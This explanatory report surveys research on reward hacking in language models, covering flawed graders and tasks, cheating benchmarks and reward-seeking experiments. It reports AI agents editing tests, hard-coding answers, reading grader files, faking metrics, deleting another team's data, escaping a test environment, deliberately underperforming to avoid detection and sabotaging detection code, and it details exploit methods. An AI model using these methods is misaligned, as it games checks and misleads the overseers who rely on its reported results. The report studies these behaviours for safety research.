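*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* argues that reward hacking gets worse as models get smarter, because a stronger policy searches harder for easy ways to exploit a simplified score. A forum article, *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, says that many recent exploits would have been too difficult for any model before 2024, even one inclined to try them. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports a threshold in model size, with hacking visible only in the larger models, at a rate of 48 percent with 7 billion parameters and 65 percent with 14 billion.

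The opposing argument is that more capable models understand better what people want and have less need to cheat. *EvilGenie* (2025), a test of reward hacking in programming, found lower rates in the more capable of Anthropic's reasoning models. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large tasks, each with a written specification and visible tests that checked features one at a time. Hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but the stronger models did better on the hidden ones.

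Zhao and colleagues measure reward hacking by the gap between visible and hidden results, but the gap can also reflect a lack of skill. An agent making an honest attempt at a database may get each feature working alone and still be unable to combine them. Part of the stronger models' advantage may therefore come from greater skill rather than less reward hacking. Some failures, however, were clear exploits, including a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised answers to the tests. The gap in the worst tenth of runs also grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size, and giving agents more attempts did not reliably reduce it.

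Comparisons between finished models cannot separate the effect of capability from that of training, because developers may have trained a more capable, newer model on better graders or specifically against cheating. *EvalSafetyGap* therefore does not infer a general effect of scale from such comparisons. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) makes a more informative comparison, between DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero, a variant of it with additional reinforcement learning. The exploit rate was 0.6 percent for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9 percent for R1-Zero. This suggests that reinforcement learning itself increased exploitation, though this is only one pair of models, and the extra training also changed R1-Zero's capabilities.

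Much of the disagreement may depend on whether honest work can earn as much reward as the exploit. Suppose a grader gives 1 for a correct program and also 1 for a program that cheats. A model that solves 20 percent of tasks honestly gains 0.8 per task on average by cheating, while one that solves 98 percent gains only 0.02. Greater capability then removes most of the incentive to cheat, at least until the tasks get harder. Consistent with this, *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports that the rate of hacking rose with task difficulty for most of the five models tested.

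But if the grader gives more for the exploit than for the best honest work, greater skill does not remove the incentive. In the traffic example, blocking the ramp produces a higher average speed than even the best driving. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested an extreme reward of this kind on models that answer questions about images. The reward was 5 points for one exact phrase of refusal and −1 for anything else. As the models grew from 2 to 8 billion parameters, the rate of hacking stayed between 48 and 53 percent with the training algorithm GRPO and at 67 to 68 percent with RLOO. With DAPO, it fell from 67 to 46 percent, so the incentive alone does not determine the result.

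Yao and colleagues also used a less extreme reward, which scored the form of an answer and favoured refusals. The rate of hacking fell from 43 percent in the smallest model to 18 percent in the largest, which had 32 billion parameters. But a separate judge rated 55 percent of the largest model's answers as worse than those it gave before reinforcement learning. When the reward also compared answers with a reference answer, that share fell to 26 percent, and average quality improved at every model size.

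## What goes wrong in the tasks and graders used to train language models?

How much a model can gain by cheating depends on the training task. It gains little if it can earn full reward honestly, but if honest work earns no reward, it has nothing to lose by cheating. Each task also comes with its own grader, so a developer who trains on a thousand tasks has in effect written a thousand small reward functions, any of which can be misspecified.

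### The parts of a task

A mathematics question needs only a prompt and a grader, but a task for an agent usually also has a workspace and tools. The workspace is a set of files on a sealed-off computer, such as the code of a buggy program. The tools let the model run commands and read or write files. When the model finishes, the grader inspects the result and returns a number.

The tasks in the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* work this way, although their purpose is to measure exploits in finished models. A program generates the files for one version of a task, along with a private record of how to grade it. The model reads the instructions, works in a sealed-off computer for up to 15 minutes and puts its results in an output folder. A grader outside that computer then recomputes the right answer, using data the model has not seen, and passes or fails the result. In training, that mark would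 be the reward for every action in the run, whether or not the action helped to solve the problem.

Suppose a prompt asks for a function that returns True if a whole number is prime and False if it isn't. The grader runs three tests: 7 should give True, 8 should give False and 13 should give True. This function passes all three:

```
def is_prime(n):
    return n in (7, 13)
```

One function that passes the tests only checks whether its input is on a list of two numbers. Another returns True for every odd number. A model has to see or guess the tests to write the list, but it could write the odd-number rule by mistake. Either function earns the same reward as a correct one.

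Adding tests helps less than one might expect. Most numbers are not prime, so the list gives the right answer for 77 of the numbers from 1 to 100. With ten added tests on random numbers from that range, the list would still pass all ten about 7 percent of the time.

### Graders that accept wrong work

Shang and colleagues describe unit tests as inherently incomplete, and point out that rewards for mathematics usually ignore the intermediate steps and can misread the final answer. If the right answer is 13, a checker that searches for "13" anywhere in the model's text accepts "12, 13 or 14", so a model can score well by listing many numbers. A checker that takes the last number in the text rejects "13, which I checked in 2 ways". Awarding partial credit doesn't easily solve the problem, because a policy can stall on half-right answers.

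Developers often use another language model to judge work that no program can check. The judge's assessment may depend on style as well as substance, as the stock opening line in Raychev and colleagues' story-writing experiment suggests.

A judge that works well at the start of training may work badly later. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, cite earlier experiments in which policies trained against a judge learned to cheat too subtly for it to notice, or to trick it by impersonating it. Training penalises the cheating that the judge catches and reinforces the cheating it misses. *EvilGenie* reports that a language-model judge was highly effective at spotting clear cases of cheating in programming. But the study tested finished models, so it doesn't show how well the judge would work if a policy were trained against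 it.

### Graders that reject correct work

A grader that rejects correct work can encourage exploits, even though those rejections don't directly reward bad work. They lower the average reward for honest work, so any exploit that still passes earns more by comparison.

Suppose a policy solves its tasks correctly 99 percent of the time and, the other 1 percent of the time, uses an exploit that always passes. If the grader rejects a share f of the correct solutions, they receive an average reward of 1 − f, while the exploit receives 1. With exact gradients and a separate logit for each behaviour, as in the earlier example of an exploit that takes over late, the exploit becomes as common as correct solutions after about 54/f units of training time. That is 540 units if the grader rejects 10 percent of correct solutions, 180 if it rejects 30 percent and 54 if it rejects them all.

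A task is impossible if the grader rejects every correct solution, for example because one test contradicts the instructions. Training on such a task can reinforce only cheating. The GRPO algorithm compares a group of attempts at the same task. If every attempt fails, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing. If a single attempt passes by cheating, it gets the extra weight that GRPO gives to rare successes.

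### Workspaces that expose the answer

Even a grader that judges every result correctly can reward the wrong behaviour if the agent has access to the answers. In one task in the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, the agent must search a 50-megabyte log for records that match certain times and error codes, which takes about eight tool calls. In one run, OpenAI's model o3 listed the files in the workspace, found an index that belonged to the grader and copied the answers from it in two calls. The output was correct, so the grader passed it. The benchmark detected the exploit only because it also logs which files the agent reads.

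A workspace can also expose the scoring code. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a small prediction model and report its accuracy. It read the program that checked submissions and saw that the program only looked for three numbers and a model file. It then made up plausible numbers and submitted an empty file, which passed the automated checks. A separate recomputation on hidden data revealed the exploit. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) studies a more direct version of the problem, in which the agent raises its reported score by modifying the evaluation code instead of improving its model.

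Another weakness of tasks taken from real software is that their solutions are already public. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 programming problems, asks agents to fix bugs that the original programmers fixed long ago. The US standards agency NIST warns that an agent may be able to look up a newer version of the code. NIST also checked runs on Cybench, a set of 40 cybersecurity challenges, for solutions found online, and identified only three cases for GPT-5, one for o3 and none for the other models. On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, some models copied solutions from the projects' histories of code changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

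A model may also pass a task by remembering the answer. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI staff considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a parameter called "edit_only", which the problem description doesn't clearly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that a later version of the software had introduced this parameter. Few people would call that cheating, but a grader gives it the same score as a solution that comes from skill at fixing bugs.

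Agents that share a workspace can copy exploits from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. Of the agents told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round, when the shared record of their teammates' work was still empty. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected".

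Vaid did not train these agents, so the results concern imitation and not reinforcement. But a shared record could also be harmful in training. An exploit that starts out rare usually spreads slowly through policy gradient updates, and copying from the record could make it common at once.

### How common the flaws are

Developers keep most of their training tasks private, so the best public evidence comes from benchmarks, which are built in much the same way. Each problem in SWE-bench Verified consists of a bug report, the code before the fix, and tests that the original programmers' fix passes. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems and keeping 500.

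That review missed many faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February, describes a second audit. It covered the 138 problems that o3 had failed to solve consistently over 64 runs, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4 percent, or 82 problems:

| Fault | Problems | Example |
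|---|---|---|
| Tests demand details that the description doesn't mention | 49 | The tests import a function by a name that appears nowhere in the description |
| Tests check features that nobody asked for | 26 | The description covers one bug, and the tests cover three |
| Other faults | 7 | |

The 59.4 percent applies only to problems that a strong model had trouble with, and faulty tests are one reason for such trouble. The 82 faulty problems make up 16 percent of all 500, which is a minimum because the audit left out the other 362. The audit was also unlikely to find tests that are too lenient, because a model tends to pass those. It is therefore good evidence that graders reject correct work, but provides little evidence of how often they accept wrong work.

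OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a later audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, looked for both. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. In one review, AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of them broken, while in another, human engineers judged 249 broken. The first review found that tests that let incomplete fixes pass were the main fault in 4.1 percent of all tasks, but the engineers put the figure at 9.4 percent, so even careful reviewers disagree by about a factor of two on how often tests are too lenient. The filter drew partly on records of failed attempts, so it too may have missed some lenient tests.

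OpenAI attributes much of the problem to the source of the tasks. Programmers wrote the bug reports for colleagues they could discuss the details with, and wrote the tests to check one particular change. Such tests are often unsuitable for grading a model that has only the written description and may solve the problem differently. Training tasks built from the same kind of material probably start with the same faults, though nobody outside the companies knows how many the developers remove.

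Tasks that language models write need checking too. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), a benchmark for cheating in programming, used Claude Sonnet 4 to alter existing tests so that no correct solution could pass. The researchers then ran the altered tests on the original programmers' fix and on a submission that left the code unchanged, both of which should have failed. For problems from SWE-bench, one of the two passed in 8.8 percent of cases when the model had changed a single expected answer, and in 3.4 percent when it had added a contradictory test. The researchers discarded these tasks.

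*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies eight recurring types of fault from past incidents and turns them into a checklist for benchmark designers.

A fault in a grader doesn't always lead to cheating. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, built to study how cheating emerges in training. Reinforcement learning produced less cheating than the researchers expected. They suspect that the Qwen 3 models they trained tend not to carry a habit of cheating from one problem to the next. In the arithmetic experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the harm from a faulty checker also depended on the starting policy. We therefore can't predict how much cheating a model will learn from a set of training tasks just by counting the faults in them.

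### How often models exploit their tasks

Four recent tests measure cheating in finished models. Zhong and colleagues used programming tasks that models could pass only by cheating, whereas the tasks in the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* have honest solutions. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which measures cheating on cybersecurity tasks. In December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of cheating on ordinary tasks.

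| Test | What counts as cheating | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | Passing tests that contradict the instructions | GPT-5: 76%, 54% or 2.9%, depending on the set of tasks |
| *Reward Hacking Benchmark* | Any of six kinds of exploit, even if the final answer is correct | 0% to 13.9% across 13 models |
| AISI | Attempting something forbidden or outside the task's scope | 7.8% to 14.1% across five models |
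| Gray Swan | Fooling the scorer, undermining the purpose of the task or crossing a boundary | 0.8% to 62.8% across 20 models |

These rates are not comparable, because some tasks can be passed honestly and others can't. The model o3 cheated on 49 percent of one set of impossible tasks, which it could pass only by cheating. Its exploit rate was 11.8 percent in the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, where it could do the work without a shortcut.

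#### Impossible tasks

In *ImpossibleBench*, the equivalent of the prime-number task would be a test that passes only code that classifies 7 as not prime. The instructions tell the model to follow the description and not to edit the tests, so any pass counts as cheating. This makes the measurement unusually clear, since nobody has to interpret what the model did.

The models cheated in four main ways. They edited the tests anyway, or wrote code that recognised a particular test and returned the expected output. They also made the function count its calls so that it could return two different outputs for the same input. The most elaborate method was to return an object that evaluates as equal to anything compared with it. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods.

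Small changes in the set-up greatly affected how often models cheated. GPT-5 cheated on 76 percent of the altered problems from SWE-bench, where it worked with many files and several tools, but on only 2.9 percent of similarly altered problems that required a single function and provided no tools. On another set of single-function problems, GPT-5 cheated 92 percent of the time under a loose prompt and 1 percent of the time when the prompt told it to stop and explain any faulty test. Under this stricter prompt, o3 still cheated on 33 percent of tasks. The published comparison between models uses the strict prompt, so its results would probably differ with prompts like those ordinary users write.

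#### Tasks with an honest solution

The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* uses longer tasks, such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up code. It detects exploits by applying fixed rules to the record of each run. In a manual check, three of 50 flagged runs were false alarms, and none of 50 unflagged runs contained a missed exploit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had an exploit rate of zero. But each model attempted only 40 separate tasks and 35 chains of linked tasks, so small differences in exploit rate are weak evidence that one model exploits less than another.

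The benchmark also has harder versions of its tasks, with more data and tighter limits but the same opportunities to cheat. A successful honest solution typically took 23 tool calls instead of 12. Every model had a higher exploit rate on the harder versions. For o3 it rose from 11.8 to 19.6 percent, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 0 to 1.8 percent, though an increase that small in a single model could be due to chance. Because the exploits had not become easier, this supports the idea that models cheat more when honest work takes more effort.

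In the chains, where each task builds on the last, the exploit rate rose sharply at the fifth step. The agent can check its own results in the first four steps, but the grader judges the fifth against data the agent can't see. The benchmark's author suggests that agents are more likely to take shortcuts when they can't verify their work. The fifth step also comes late in a long job, which may explain part of the rise.

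#### Forbidden shortcuts in cybersecurity tests

AISI's tasks require a model to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated computer system, within set limits. Models went beyond those limits by searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems other than the target, and probing the evaluation software for the answer. AISI used a language model to look for such behaviour in the record of each run.

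*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models cheated in some of their 475 runs. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1 percent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6 percent, GPT-5.5 in 11.4 percent, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1 percent and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 percent. If the runs are independent, a rate near 10 percent has a margin of error of about 2.7 percentage points, so the gap between the highest and lowest rates is unlikely to be due to chance, but the order of the three OpenAI models could be.

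These figures count attempts, and most of them may have achieved nothing. AISI says that, to the best of its knowledge, no model got away with cheating in the capability results it has published. The figures are also minimums, because the monitor can miss cases. Asking the models afterwards wasn't a reliable way to find those cases, since they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning didn't reliably reveal cheating either. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, 72 percent of exploits by models with visible reasoning came with an explicit justification, but AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it.

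A configuration mistake made one of AISI's tasks impossible. The model working on it tried to reach AISI's evaluation systems by running code on an outside service. This set off a security alert but did no damage. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face and four other organisations, according to Digital Trends' *AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI were caught breaking the rules again*.

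#### Ordinary tasks

Gray Swan's test, which covers 25 scenarios, has the widest range of results. A model's score is the average share of runs in which it cheated. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest score, 0.8 percent. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8 percent, and that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 4.1 percent. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0 percent, so rates can differ greatly between models from the same company.

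Gray Swan counts more kinds of behaviour as cheating than the programming tests do. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. This satisfied the literal request but harmed the people it was meant to help. A test that only detects grader tampering would not have counted this as cheating.

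An average over 25 scenarios also doesn't show how the cheating is distributed. A model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the others scores 4 percent, and so does a model that cheats in one run out of 25 in every scenario. The first has a specific weakness that a developer might find and fix, while the second could cheat on almost any task. Claude Opus 5.5's uncertainty range runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so its exact place in the ranking is uncertain, but the gap between it and Gemini 3.8 Flash is far too large to be due to chance.

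## Does training on exploitable rewards make models pursue reward itself?

Most exploits work on only one task. A function that hard-codes the primes in one set of tests fails on another, and the grader's index that o3 found helps only with that log search. But a model trained on thousands of tasks could learn to find out what the grader checks and deliver it, which would work on all of them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking, and defines it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards.

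Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking. The boat in CoastRunners hacked its reward without a concept of a grader. A reward-seeker does what its designers want whenever it expects the grader to reward that. For example, it would write a correct prime-number function if it expected thorough tests, but might write a list instead if it expected only three tests.

### One habit for every task

Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,000 programming tasks, each with a different flaw in its grader. A trick that exploits one flaw earns reward on only one task, but the habit of asking what the grader checks can earn reward on all of them. Højmark and colleagues therefore expect this habit to become more common as developers do more reinforcement learning. They also expect it to spread as models gain situational awareness, knowledge of their own circumstances such as how developers train and test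 them.

Adding more varied tasks is the usual remedy when an agent has learned the wrong goal. In one case, an agent learned to run to the right through each level of a game instead of collecting the coin it was rewarded for. Adding levels with the coin elsewhere would correct this, because an agent that ran past the coin would lose reward. But a reward-seeker that correctly predicts what each new grader will reward scores as well as a model that cares about the task, so training does not penalise it.

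### Reinforcement without a goal

Alex Turner made the best-known argument against this expectation in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. Reward is a number that the training algorithm uses to change the network, and the network does not have to represent or pursue that number. When the kitchen robot puts a mug away and earns reward, the update strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as "if there is a mug in view, grip it". It strengthens computations about reward only if they contributed to the action. Turner concluded that trained agents will probably not come to value reward primarily for its own sake.

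Both sides accept that training strengthens whatever computations lead to reward, but they disagree about whether these will include reasoning about the grader. A small network that plays a boat-racing game is unlikely to reason about its grader, but a language model is trained on text about graders, tests and reinforcement learning before its own reinforcement learning begins.

The two views predict different behaviour once something changes:

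| Change | A model with task-specific habits | A reward-seeking model |
|---|---|---|
| It comes to believe that the grader rewards something else | Behaves much as before | Follows the new belief |
| It meets a grader with an unfamiliar flaw | Misses the flaw unless it resembles a familiar one | Looks for the flaw and may find it |
| No grader is present | Keeps its habits | Has no clear target, so its behaviour is hard to predict |
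| It gains control of the scoring process | Has no particular reason to use it | May raise its own score |

Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a matter of degree that varies with the setting, so a model might reason about graders in programming tasks and rely on ordinary habits in conversation. Under their definition, a reward-seeking model may want the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. Turner's claim concerns only the first motive, so evidence of reward-seeking doesn't necessarily refute it.

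### When reward-seeking outcompetes local skill

*Physics of RL* (2026), a forum post, turns the argument about many tasks into a toy model. Every attempt at a task either involves reasoning about reward or relies on local skill, meaning an ability to do the task without such reasoning. Four quantities determine which kind of attempt wins:

- The skill gap is how much more reward one kind of attempt earns at the start.
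- Learnability is how fast each skill improves with practice.
- Transfer is how much a change in one environment carries over to others.
- Diversity is the number of different environments.

In a single environment, reward-seeking can prevail over the local skill in two ways. It may start with a higher success rate and spread before the local skill catches up, or it may start level or behind but soon overtake the local skill by improving faster.

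The policy gradient rule gives a small version of such a model. Let p be the share of attempts that reason about the grader, x the success rate of those attempts, and y the success rate of the others. A success earns 1, so the average reward is px + (1 − p)y. If p, x and y each have their own logit, the logits grow at these rates:

- Reward-seeking habit: p(1 − p)(x − y)
- Reward-seeking skill: p × x(1 − x)
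- Local skill: (1 − p) × y(1 − y)

The habit spreads only while x is greater than y, and each skill improves only through the attempts that use it.

Suppose attempts that reason about the grader succeed 50 percent of the time at first, while other attempts succeed 1 percent of the time. Let p be the share of attempts that reason about the grader. If p is small, the model mostly practises the task without reasoning about the grader, and the success rate of those attempts catches up after about 110 units of time. Until then, reward-seeking has a lead of up to 0.49, which adds up to about 48 over the whole period. While p is small, 1/p falls by roughly this total. Reward-seeking therefore takes over only if 1/p starts below about 48, so p must start above about 2 percent. If p starts much lower, the model learns to do the task without thinking about the grader.

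Now suppose there are ten such environments. Each local skill helps only in its own environment, but reasoning about the grader in one environment makes it equally more likely in all ten. The habit gains ten times as much before the local skills catch up, so it can start ten times rarer and still win:

| Environments | Starting share needed with full training in each environment | Starting share needed with 1,000 units of training in total |
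|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 0.02% | 0.2% |

The middle column gives a straight line if we plot the number of environments against the starting share on logarithmic axes. *Physics of RL* found a roughly straight line in its own model too. It also simulated environments that differed in difficulty and in how similar they were, and the slope was much the same for three ways of arranging them.

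In the last column, total training is fixed at 1,000 units. With 100 environments, each local skill gets 10 units of practice and its success rate stays near 1 percent, while the reward-seeking habit benefits from all 1,000. Greater variety favours the habit here because it leaves less practice for each local skill. Adding environments beyond about ten makes no further difference, because reward-seeking already keeps almost its full lead throughout training.

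These results depend on assumptions about transfer. If local skills carried over between environments as well as the habit does, extra environments would speed up both and leave the starting share needed in this example unchanged. Some skills unrelated to reward-seeking, such as arithmetic and debugging, do carry over. A reader of the post also pointed out that reasoning about a grader may depend on local skill. Knowing that the tests will be thorough doesn't help a model that can't write the program, so the large initial lead in the example is plausible mainly for tasks the model can pass by cheating.

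The post acknowledges other simplifications in its model, which sorts every attempt into one of two kinds, treats reward-seeking as a single quantity and assumes that practising one kind of skill never improves the other. If local learning also helped the attempts that reason about reward, reward-seeking would win more easily. A penalty for long reasoning would make it harder for reward-seeking to win. The post proposes measuring skill gaps and transfer in small language models and then checking whether reward-seeking can start out rarer and still win when training is more varied.

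#### Measuring why a trait spreads

In December 2026, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* introduced Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a model trait more or less common. Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research wanted to replace qualitative arguments about these pressures with quantities that researchers can compare and test. They checked the framework on several reinforcement learning pipelines. It predicts that more varied training with the same amount of computation favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking.

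A trait can become more common during training without earning any reward. In the experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues, the refusals of "Alice" spread this way because her answers were rewarded. Similarly, a rise in reward-seeking during training doesn't by itself prove that reward-seeking earned the reward. A developer who wants to prevent it needs to know whether it did, since removing flaws from the graders helps only if those flaws were causing reward-seeking to be rewarded.

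### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A reward-seeker and a model that tries to do what its developers intend behave the same way as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what models believed about the grader and measured whether their behaviour changed too.

They could have stated the grader's preference in the prompt, but capable models may recognise this as a test. In one of their examples, a model sided with users and said that graders would reward this. In another, OpenAI's gpt-5.5 treated the contrast between grader and user as a test and wrote the code in the style the user preferred. A reward-seeker could therefore pass a test for reward-seeking by working out what the testers wanted.

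The researchers instead trained two copies of each model on synthetic documents, written like ordinary internet text, that described the preferences of two authorities. One copy might learn that the grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way to write repetition in Python) and that users prefer for-loops, while the other would learn the reverse. Both copies then did the same programming task, which didn't mention these preferences.

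Suppose the grader's preference for a style adds g to the log-odds of using it (the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of using it to the probability of not using it), and the users' preference adds u. The log-odds rise by g − u in the first copy and fall by g − u in the second, so the gap between the copies is 2(g − u). A positive gap means that the grader has more influence than the users. A gap of zero means that they have equal influence, so the model may still be responding to the grader.

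#### Results for o3

The researchers applied this method to checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different stages of training) from a run in which OpenAI trained o3 for capabilities, without safety training. Across 14 programming evaluations, they measured three features of coding style: list comprehensions, double quotation marks and defensive coding (extra checks against errors). Each point on their averaged curves is based on roughly 25,000 attempts.

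On average, the gap in favour of the grader grew from early to late checkpoints, though the size of the trend varied between evaluations. When the documents contrasted two other authorities, such as users and developers, the gap stayed flat or changed comparatively little. Højmark and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly increased sensitivity to the grader. That is the simplest reading, but a flat gap between users and developers could also mean that both lost influence equally. Either way, the grader's influence grew relative to that of the people it stands in for.

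An honesty test had higher stakes. The model had explicitly promised a supervisor to be honest, and it could complete a programming task only by breaking that promise. One copy learned that the grader rewards completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. This is how often each copy broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Taught that the grader rewards completion | Taught that the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
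|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each rate comes from about 300 attempts, so chance variation between attempts cannot explain the difference between the checkpoints. When they believed the grader rewarded honesty, the late checkpoint was the more honest of the two, with a rate of 9 percent against 24 percent for the earlier one. Its honesty now depended more on what it thought the grader would reward, but training had not made it generally dishonest.

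Both copies of the early checkpoint broke the promise much less often than the same checkpoint had before it was trained on any documents. Højmark and colleagues suspect that training on so much text about honesty also made both copies more honest. This complicates comparisons with the original model, but it doesn't explain why the two copies of the late checkpoint differed so much, since both were trained on text about honesty.

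The choice was often explicit in the late checkpoint's written reasoning. In another example, a user asked for an odd number, but data attached to the request showed that the grader rewarded even ones, and a late checkpoint knowingly ignored the user. The researchers picked this example because it was striking, so it doesn't show how common such reasoning is. In their tests for reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints reasoned explicitly about the grader in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts but did what the grader rewarded in 39 to 42 percent. Reading a model's reasoning would therefore miss some of the cases where it acts as the grader rewards.

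The researchers also tested two versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, the ordinary one and one that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the ordinary model and 86 in the cheating one. Because the two versions differ by a known kind of training, the result makes it more plausible that learning to cheat increases reward-seeking in general. But developers don't normally set out to teach a model to cheat, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about ordinary training.

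#### What remains after safety training

The o3 results come from checkpoints from before safety training, which OpenAI's users never had access to. In a comment on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a researcher who had studied o3's reasoning said the biggest question was how much of this tendency goes away and how much is only masked. The researcher thought it was "definitely not completely undone".

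Penalising bad behaviour may mask reward-seeking. Suppose developers penalise a model for breaking promises. A model that aims to do what they intend may learn to keep promises, while a reward-seeker may only learn that graders dislike broken promises in situations like those in training. Both would then behave well in tests. As preliminary support, Højmark and colleagues cite earlier work in which training against scheming generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders during that training.

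Released models and their training snapshots show related behaviour. Højmark and colleagues report that early snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and adjusted their output to suit. Anthropic also documented a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorised access to the correct labels for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse answer because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". That model considered how its work might be judged, but it gave up some of its score to avoid detection, so it doesn't fit the simplest picture of a model that always pursues the highest score.

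### A replication that found no effect

Olmo 3 is a language model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, which come from automatic checks such as tests or known answers. This lets outsiders repeat the o3 experiment on a public model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports an attempt to do so during a training course in AI safety. The effect did not replicate. The documents, code and results are public, so others can check whether the method was at fault.

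Several possible explanations are compatible with the o3 result. Olmo 3 probably had much less reinforcement learning than o3, and Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow with training. Olmo 3's tasks may have been less varied or their graders harder to exploit, which would give reward-seeking less of an advantage. Olmo 3 may also have started with less knowledge of graders, which could have made reward-seeking too rare to take over, since in the toy model a habit that starts out too rare never does.

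The synthetic documents also may not have changed Olmo's beliefs enough. If neither copy of a model believes what it has read about the grader, the two will behave alike however strongly the model seeks reward. Asking both copies what the grader prefers would test this directly. Alternatively, something specific to o3's training may have caused its reward-seeking, in which case the effect may be uncommon. The Olmo result is at least evidence against the idea that all reinforcement learning with automatic graders produces a measurable shift towards the grader.

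### A narrower kind of reward-seeking

Turner returned to the subject in *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, arguing that a model that edits tests to pass them may have learned only that passing tests is good, without caring about the reward that follows. One commenter largely agrees, and doubts that o3 would short-circuit its reward if it could. The commenter thinks o3 wants to "solve the task" in certain kinds of programming work, and that this desire probably doesn't extend much further. But they also think reinforcement learning could make sufficiently capable models at least partly seek whatever training favours, and that this could be dangerous for similar reasons.

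The o3 experiment supports this middle position better than either extreme. If the late checkpoint had only learned to complete tasks by any means, it should have broken its promise about equally often whatever it believed about the grader. Instead, it broke the promise 87 percent of the time under one belief and 9 percent under the other. Its beliefs about the grader therefore influenced its behaviour in a situation that had nothing to do with style or test files. But the experiment didn't offer the model control over its own reward, so it gives no evidence that the model would have used that control.

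The problem may also appear only in some settings. Puria (2026) argues in *Puria's Shortform* that models which follow automatic graders to the letter do so mainly when they think such a grader is present, and attend more to what people mean when a person is judging. If so, a developer who removed general information about graders from a model's training data could make the problem worse. The model would still learn to satisfy the letter of a task, but it might no longer associate that habit with automatic graders and could apply it to work for people too. Puria presents this as a possible scenario, not the most likely one.

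### From cheating to other misconduct

Learning to cheat could also change how a model behaves when no reward is at stake. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a pretrained language model descriptions of ways to cheat on programming tests, either in synthetic documents or in the prompt. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on programming tasks where these methods worked, chosen from tasks Anthropic had used to train its own models. One method was to exit the program with a success signal before the tests could run.

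The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same time, it began to misbehave in tests unrelated to passing programming tasks. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals of its own and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to help write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 percent of cases, although nothing in the training had rewarded sabotage.

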